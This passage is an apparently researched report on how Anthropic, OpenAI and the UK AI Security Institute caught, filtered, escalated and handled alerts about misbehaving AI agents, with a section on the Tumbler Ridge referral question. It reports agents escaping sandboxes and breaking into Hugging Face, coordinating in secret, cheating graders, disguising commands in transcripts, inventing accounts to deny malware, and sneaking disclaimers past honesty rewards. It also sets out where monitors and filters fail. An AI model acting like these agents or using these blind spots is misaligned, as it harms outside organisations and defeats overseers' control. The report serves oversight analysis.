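| Effect of the filters | Not tested | Removed 95% of flags; four of five test transcripts passed | Cut false flags about 185-fold; lost most true flags in two cases |
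| Agent runs read by researchers each week | About 20 | About 50 | About 50 |

In February the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another program summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. If each flag took six minutes to check, checking all 10,000 would take 1,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 25 people. Agent transcripts can be very long, so the real total would probably be higher.

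Anthropic tested the February monitor on several sets of artificial attacks, and it caught over 90% of each set. But the company did not test the filter that determined which of the monitor's flags a person might see.

The figures for August suggest that this was a serious omission. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters reduced false flags by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true ones. In the earlier example of a monitor with about 1,000 false flags and ten true ones, such a filter would leave five or six false flags. If it also removed half of the true ones, five would remain. About half of the remaining flags would then be real, so reviewers would have good reason to read them carefully, but they would not see the flags for the other five hazards.

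Mowshowitz argues that this loss is probably acceptable if random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still be caught. It is much more dangerous if the filters consistently miss the same kind of behaviour. The lost flags on Mythos Preview's two mass deletions are some evidence that they do.

Despite these losses, the pipeline has found real problems. Anthropic reported in April that the pipeline had revealed several of the most important dangerous actions Mythos Preview took during internal use, and some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

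By August the monitors checked for deception, sabotage, damage to security, attempts to avoid observation, severe violations of what the user wanted, and anything that contributed to one of eight routes to catastrophe. They skipped steps in which an agent used no tool, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that an agent could use those steps to plan or to persuade the user. He would give every output a small random chance of inspection and also flag anything the monitor can't explain. Anthropic samples 0.02% of all traffic, but not consistently.

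The monitors also depend on agents writing down their actual reasoning. If training rewards or punishes a model for its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but found that errors had exposed the chain of thought to the reward calculation in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and in between 0.2% and 2.7% for the other recent models it listed. According to Mowshowitz, the company believes this exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

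### Deciding what to do about a flag

In both February and April, Anthropic wrote that after a reviewer reported a worrying case, the company was more likely to assign a well-staffed team if the problem was major, such as models cheating in training, and less likely to investigate if the failure was rare and had no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible way to ration researchers' time, but a new kind of hazard is rare when it first appears, and its path to harm may not be clear until later.

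An investigation can lead staff to reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions, add a security patch or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic expects these investigations to catch blatant misconduct but says they may miss subtler cases where the evidence is ambiguous. Neither account of the process includes a deadline, whereas a patient's NEWS2 score determines who should respond and how soon.

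METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored those models.

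METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. Monitoring at these companies could not rule out a small rogue deployment, and the agents' limited abilities were part of the protection. METR expected that protection to weaken substantially within months. Its assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026, and developers have released much more capable models since.

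### Where flags failed

All six failures in the table are Anthropic's, mostly because the company has published enough about them to show where in the handling of a flag each one occurred. This doesn't show that its monitoring is worse than other companies'.

| Failure | Stage | Time it lasted or went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored agents deleted jobs | Before a flag | Unknown |
| Contractors' traffic ran without biological classifiers | Before a flag | About 11 months |
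| Models in tests reached real systems | Before a flag | Up to about seven months |
| Flags on two mass deletions disappeared | Filtering | Unknown |
| Reviewers dismissed flags on faulty training environments | Recognition | Unknown |
| Faulty environments appeared faster than staff could fix them | Containment | Until a freeze of about a month |

Half of these failures happened before a monitor had raised any flag. In the first, according to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but no monitoring record exists to confirm this. The company has since added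 controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

The gap in the biological classifiers lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. It affected the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and many had no screening that could have stopped even someone with modest resources who wanted to build a weapon.

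Flags were neither recorded nor sent to anyone, so no reviewer could have caught this by being more careful. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

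People read 92 transcripts from a period with 133 million exchanges, so the reassuring result depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having picked the right ones. The gap also led Anthropic to underestimate its own risk. In February, while the classifiers were still off, the company rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. It now says the rating should have been low rather than very low.

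A third gap was in evaluations, the tests that companies run on their models. The monitoring pipeline for employees' agents did not cover most of these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says that when Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations, they were running without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

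Anthropic found the earliest of these incidents about seven months late, and it began searching only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The logs had been available all along, but nobody had looked at them. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Flags on training environments

The last two failures in the table concern training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. If a task has a loophole or is impossible to solve honestly, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic's automated monitors check every environment before and during training, but a person has to decide what to do about each one the monitors flag.

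By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter them out or fix them. Faster review alone would not have been enough, because a faulty environment keeps affecting the model until someone removes or repairs it.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of the backlog and partly because of the discovery that some training runs had accidentally used the models' chains of thought. The quality teams rebuilt the review process while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and returned them to training only after they had been repaired and had passed a new certification.

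The freeze gave staff time to catch up, but it could not ensure they judged each flag correctly. Anthropic does not say how many genuine flags reviewers dismissed as false positives. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria alone would probably give reviewers more work, so the company also needs more precise flags to avoid another backlog.

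To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, so it does not show how much harm a few of them do among many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments it missed contributed to the July incidents.

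An earlier case went better. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model that predated these habits, and changed the training environments. Staff could undo the problem completely because they caught it during training, whereas an agent's actions on another organisation's servers are much harder to reverse.

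### What outsiders can judge

GovAI argues that outsiders can't tell from published figures how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring works. Both companies test their monitors with artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour. A high flag rate on these transcripts shows that the flagging step works, but not how many of the transcripts reach a reviewer or what the reviewer does next.

Suppose two companies each plant 100 such transcripts, and both monitors flag 95. At the first company, 90 get through the filters and reviewers escalate 80. At the second, 50 get through and reviewers escalate 20. Both can truthfully report a flag rate of 95%, although the first company escalates four times as many of the attacks.

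OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as worrying. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. If 100 out of 200 cases of misbehaviour are blatant, employees might report 20 of those. A monitor that catches every blatant case and none of the subtle ones would flag all 20 reported cases but miss half of the misbehaviour.

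GovAI asks companies to publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of artificial attack transcripts that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks them to make the artificial attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures are otherwise uninformative.

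Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence on the first figure and some on the second. Its April test of the filters used only five transcripts, too few to support firm conclusions. If a test used 100 transcripts and 80 reached a reviewer, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%. The share that reviewers escalate would be harder to measure well, because reviewers who know a test is under way will probably read more carefully than usual. A company would have to mix the test transcripts into the normal queue without telling the reviewers.

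Publishing descriptions of monitoring may be risky, because future models could learn from them where it is weak. Anthropic left details of its monitors' known weaknesses out of the public version of its April update for this reason. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the pipeline found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. The worst known weaknesses are therefore among those Anthropic withheld, and outsiders know nothing specific about them. The risk is much smaller for most of GovAI's figures, because knowing an overall escalation rate or detection time would help a model very little in avoiding being caught.

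Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access, but they then depend on its cooperation. Any of the four companies in METR's assessment could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information. The companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned an omission only when it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn from the assessment that internal monitoring had important limits in early 2026, but not which company's monitoring was best.

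Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it had not done so for the August one. The company did have Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and Slack messages. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for completely removing one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A review by the company's own model is hardly independent, but this one did identify an important omission.

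The rules for escalation are also hard to see from outside. In a September 2026 letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar asked for the internal protocols that determine when staff must tell the company's leadership about an incident and when the company must tell the government and those affected.

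## Why did early alerts not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face break-in is the best publicly documented case of how an AI company handled its warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI published a timeline, much of it precise to the minute. In the seven weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed three times that agents were doing things the company had tried to prevent. They investigated at least two of these incidents, but the testing either continued or soon resumed.

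The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI storage service. During training in May, some agents received tasks that required files they could not reach. They began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May they were using it to access the internet.

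Similar behaviour appeared in June and July in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July were among those 198.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

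According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they believed a grader would check their method and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check their method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

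The table counts days from 11 July, when Hugging Face's servers first gave up confidential data.

| Date | Event | Days from breach | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | −46 | Escalation |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and leave the evaluation running | −14 | Recognition, then escalation |
| 5 July | An outage exposes a takeover of Artifactory, which staff partly repair | −6 | Containment |
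| 7 July | Evaluations resume | −4 | Containment |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | 0 to +2 | No flag |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | +5 | Recognition |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the runs | +8 | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | +9 | |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all work on the research model | +14 | |

### The warnings before the break-in

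Both of OpenAI's August accounts, the technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mention the May sighting, but neither identifies the team or anyone it told. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so news of the sighting evidently had not reached them. That makes it a failure of escalation, although the team may also have failed to recognise the danger.

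Acting on this warning might have had the largest effect, because OpenAI was training its new research models in May and June. OpenAI later reviewed one training run behind the model that led the attack and found that agents increasingly shared data with one another without permission. Training then reinforced this behavior. If OpenAI had closed off the message board in May, the model might have had less chance to learn to use one, but nobody has tested this.

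On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and knew about the message board, but they let the run continue. They understood what the agents were doing but apparently not how dangerous it was, so this was mainly a failure to recognize the hazard.

Escalation then failed. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board in June. Hospitals have the same problem when a nurse knows that a patient is getting worse but the doctor in charge does not.

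Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route by which agents had become administrators. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July.

That response was quick, but it mostly repaired the flaw the agents had used, and they could look for others. The rebuild erased their messages but did not stop them from starting a new message board. METR dates the first of the July runs it examined to about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new board that afternoon.

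The response interval therefore depends on what counts as containment. It was eight days if taking Artifactory offline was enough. But if containment means stopping agents from escaping their test environment, it was 22 days, because OpenAI did not begin ending the runs until 19 July.

OpenAI also resumed the evaluations without the chain-of-thought monitors that it used for its internal coding agents. If the repair failed, the company would have to rely on its general security tools to detect the failure.

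### Two weeks without an alert

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July. From 8 to 13 July, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, using a section of Artifactory meant for storing copies of software. METR estimates from a sample that over 90% of the section's other entries were related to cheating and fewer than 5% looked like normal use. OpenAI had just rebuilt Artifactory because agents had taken it over, and a check of what they were storing there would probably have revealed the problem.

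The agents could also have warned someone. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to make a report. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Another agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the agents' own message board.

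OpenAI could give agents a way to contact staff, but METR's findings suggest that few would use it without training. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, and many had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The attack slowed before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no intervention that day. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

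### From Hugging Face's disclosure to the shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. In another failure of recognition, OpenAI had not connected the breach to its own agents. Making the connection then would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network.

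Those attacks set off the alert of 19 July. At 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The delay of about five and a half hours was far shorter than in June, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine that Artifactory ran on and created a new administrator account.

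OpenAI's responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using this family of research models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

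In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, as the account acknowledges. The account does not mention the May sighting or the June alert. The investigation was only two days old, and the writers may not have known about either.

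### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

The decision on 27 June has a reasonable defence. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep during the test may have looked like the test working as intended. The responders had no sign that anyone outside OpenAI had come to harm. By OpenAI's account, they also had no precedent, because the break-in was the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Nor did they have the hindsight of someone reading the timeline now, who knows which alert mattered. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month. The decision is easier to excuse if this was one of 50 alerts and the other 49 were harmless than if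 it was the only one.

The responders could have recognized that something was wrong without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another and inside their sandboxes, and the investigation found that both barriers had failed. That alone was a reason to pause, if only because a test can't measure what each agent can do alone if the agents share discoveries.

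Stronger evidence was also available at the time, because agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory on the evening of 26 June. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised user on 5 July, so searching the accounts on 27 June might well have shown how far the agents had got. OpenAI does not say whether anyone did so that day.

Stopping the June run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs launched in July. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents could do with Artifactory, and had kept similar tests closed until the agents could no longer do it. If OpenAI had made only the same partial repair it made in July, agents would probably have found another way out.

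The restart on 7 July is therefore harder to defend than the advice on 27 June. The company already had evidence that agents had taken over a shared service, and it resumed the same kind of test within two days. The leaders did not know about the message board, which explains part of that decision, but they knew about the takeover.

Outsiders cannot answer much of this question. METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards, investigation or planned changes, and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June and why they acted as they did, and it was still reviewing those decisions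 in August.

### Would the new monitoring have stopped the break-in?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come by the early hours of 10 July. The claim is plausible because agents had been on the internet for two days by then and were open about their plans in their reasoning. METR found that they often tried to deceive the automated grader but very rarely wrote about hiding from people.

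The test behind the claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, then tested them on records of the same incident. Monitors tuned this way should do well on that incident but may do worse on a new one.

OpenAI also does not say how often the monitor would have paged staff about false alarms. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, all with instructions to hack something. If the monitor wrongly paged staff about one run in 1,000, a batch of 20,000 runs would produce 20 false pages. Staff who had already investigated several of those might well assume that the real one was also about an agent following its instructions.

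The monitor's records might not have been fully reliable either. Some agents learned to make one command appear in their transcript while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. Both findings can be true if the monitors read logs other than the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but neither report explains the difference.

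The main weakness is that a page alerts people but does not stop the agents. People responded to the June alert, which came 14 days before the breach and gave far more warning than the one OpenAI now describes. If the same responders had been paged on 9 July and used the same judgement, they could have traced the page to a hacking test and left the test running, as they did in June.

An alert about an agent's stated plans would have been harder to dismiss than one about a port sweep. A day's warning would probably have been enough with OpenAI's new rule to pause after 30 minutes of doubt, since responders on 19 July took five and a half hours to stop the runs after an alert. Without that rule, the new monitor might only have produced another alert that no one acted on in time.

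### Triggers, owners and decision rights

OpenAI plans to add rules for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The first part is a set of triggers that will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. OpenAI's examples of these behaviours are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating between agents or runs without authorisation, and circumventing another organisation's security.

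The events of late May and 27 June each fit at least one of these descriptions. Such a rule would have required the June responders to report the message board even if they thought it harmless, and the leaders would probably have known about it before the outage. Staff might not follow the rule, however, since hospital staff often fail to call for help even when a patient meets fixed criteria.

Second, OpenAI will specify which teams must respond to such an incident, including security and safety staff. This addresses the gap between the people who knew about the message board and the people who managed the outage. However, several teams can respond to an incident while each assumes that another is in charge, so putting one person in charge of each incident would be safer.

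The third part is decision rights, meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. In June, on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, and it is unclear from OpenAI's report who had the final say. Staff paged about a severe alert may now end the experiment themselves.

The power to approve a restart may matter just as much, but it would not have been enough on 7 July. METR reports that OpenAI approved resuming the experiments that day, so someone already had that power. The approver also needs conditions to check, such as whether anyone has explained all the agents' unauthorised activity, whether the repair withstands a deliberate attempt to break it, and whether a monitor is running. OpenAI has not published a list of such conditions.

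In August, much of this was still planned. OpenAI was developing the triggers, and tools for responders to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once. It had already begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This requirement would have covered the July runs.

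### A response within an hour

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

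The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

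| | OpenAI, 27 June | OpenAI, 19 July | AISI, 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the alert | Port sweep | Unusual account activity | Disguised outgoing traffic |
| Time until runs began to stop | Run continued | 5.5 hours | Under 1 hour |

All three alerts came from general security tools, so a monitor built for AI agents does not explain why AISI responded quickly. At AISI, the team running the test examined the alert, and the message did not have to pass through several groups to reach people who understood it. The hazard was also easier to recognise because the agent was attacking a real project outside the institute, whereas in June OpenAI's responders saw unauthorised activity inside the company's own network.

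AISI had other advantages. It had 122 runs to stop, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Its staff had also had a week to read about what OpenAI's agents did, which probably made them quicker to believe that an alert was serious. A fairer comparison would need an AISI alert from before July.

AISI was much slower to detect the problem than to respond to it. Agents had been active for up to three days when the alert came, and a faster response could have saved at most an hour. Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report in which a member of the public warns that the proposed code contains malware. The agent denied it, then used a second fake account to support its denial. AISI acknowledges that a real-time monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

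## When should a warning be passed outside the company?

AISI and OpenAI could each contain their agents by ending their own test runs. When the hazard is a person using a chatbot, the company can close the account, but the person can open another one or carry on without a chatbot. Only someone outside the company, such as the police, a doctor or a relative, can do more, so the company has to decide whether to tell them, usually with only the conversations as evidence.

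### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

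Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account after her name became public. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. The flag, the review and the ban all came about eight months before the attack, but the ban did very little to keep her off ChatGPT.

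Survivors, bereaved families and the province are suing OpenAI. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the lawsuits claim an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that leaders overruled it. One amended complaint says the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026). No court has tested these allegations.

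| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company decide against telling the police? | Yes, although its own safety team recommended it | It considered a referral, but the account did not meet its threshold |
| Who decided? | Company leaders, with the decision in the hands of global affairs chief Chris Lehane | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and neither did chief executive Sam Altman |
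| Why? | To protect the company's reputation and valuation | It denies this |
| What did ChatGPT do? | It engaged with her violent planning and advised her on getting round its safeguards | It refused over 1,800 prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times |

OpenAI's denials mostly concern who made the decision and why. A report from outside the lawsuits makes it likely that staff disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The report does not establish that there was a formal recommendation or that anyone vetoed it.

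British Columbia argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It could have, but after a call in June, the police would still have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act and stay interested for eight months. OpenAI says in its motions that the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

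The company made that argument in September, when it asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It also argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed, but she allowed narrow redactions, such as guidance on weapons. The hearing on dismissal is on 11 February 2027, according to EconoTimes. Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

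### OpenAI's threshold, before and after

In 2025 OpenAI's policy, as Edelson quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before a warning was passed outside the company. O'Leary writes that the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" in the first account. A person can describe shootings repeatedly without ever meeting that standard if they give no date, place or victim.

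OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, escalate it or close the account. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI still notifies the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk, but reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary says that under this version the company would have referred the account it closed in June 2025.

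The key words have hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference is in how reviewers apply them, which outsiders can't see. In the letter, O'Leary promises more openness about referrals. Yet OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but not how many users the company reported to the police over violence.

O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed for violence. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether anyone did. When a company applies a looser threshold only to new flags, it leaves its earlier decisions unreviewed, including the ones that led it to change the threshold.

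Each of ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals was also a small sign that something might be wrong, but a reviewer who sees only one conversation can't see how they add up. OpenAI acknowledges in its April post that a pattern across conversations may be more worrying than any single message. But it also says that more than 10,000 of her messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. The number of refusals would have been a reason to look at her more closely, but no one could have learned from it where or when she might attack.

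### What attackers do beforehand

Research on school attackers suggests that a test based on explicit threats will miss most of them. The *Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks by 41 current or former students. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand. But in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning it, and 93% of the attackers had worried others by their behavior.

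Those percentages come from people who did attack, so they leave out students who worry others but never hurt anyone. The number of those students determines how often a looser test would be wrong. As with agents' flags, most people a loose test picks out will be harmless because real attackers are so rare.

Let p be the share of referred users who would otherwise carry out an attack, and r the chance that a referral prevents it. Then:

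referrals per attack prevented = 1 ÷ (p × r)

Suppose one referred user in 1,000 would attack and the police would prevent one such attack in ten. The company would have to refer 10,000 people to prevent one attack. If the police could prevent half of the attacks, it would have to refer only 2,000, with no change to the threshold. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But they show why the choice of threshold depends on what happens after a referral, which companies and governments have discussed much less than the threshold itself.

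Professional threat assessment tries to raise both numbers. A team that may include a psychologist, a school official and a police officer talks to the person and the people around them, and tries to find out whether the person has a plan and access to weapons. A company that has only one side's typed messages can't do most of this, so it makes little sense to expect its reviewers to establish that an attack is coming. They have to decide whether somebody better placed should look into the case, which calls for a lower standard of proof, provided that an inquiry does the person little harm.

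Some evidence suggests that such teams respond more gently. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 Virginia schools either to start using threat assessment guidelines or to wait, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools using the guidelines were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show an effect on attacks. School staff also already knew the students, whereas an AI company may not know a user's real name.

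### The duty of clinicians to warn

The closest legal precedent concerns therapists. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

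The psychologist in the case warned the police, but they did not recognise the danger. People usually cite the case as an argument for telling the police, but it is equally an example of a warning that was passed to an outside body and still failed.

OpenAI argues that it does not have a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company made a similar argument about an earlier shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned. Unlike OpenAI, a therapist has met the patient, has clinical training and treats dozens of people rather than hundreds of millions. But OpenAI's staff read the flagged conversations, which puts them closer to the therapist than to a telephone company that carries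 calls without listening.

Even if a court extended therapists' duty to warn to chatbots, it might not cover this case. In California, the duty now applies when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If OpenAI is right about the 10,000 messages, there may have been no such victim, and the duty could miss the same kind of case as the old threshold did.

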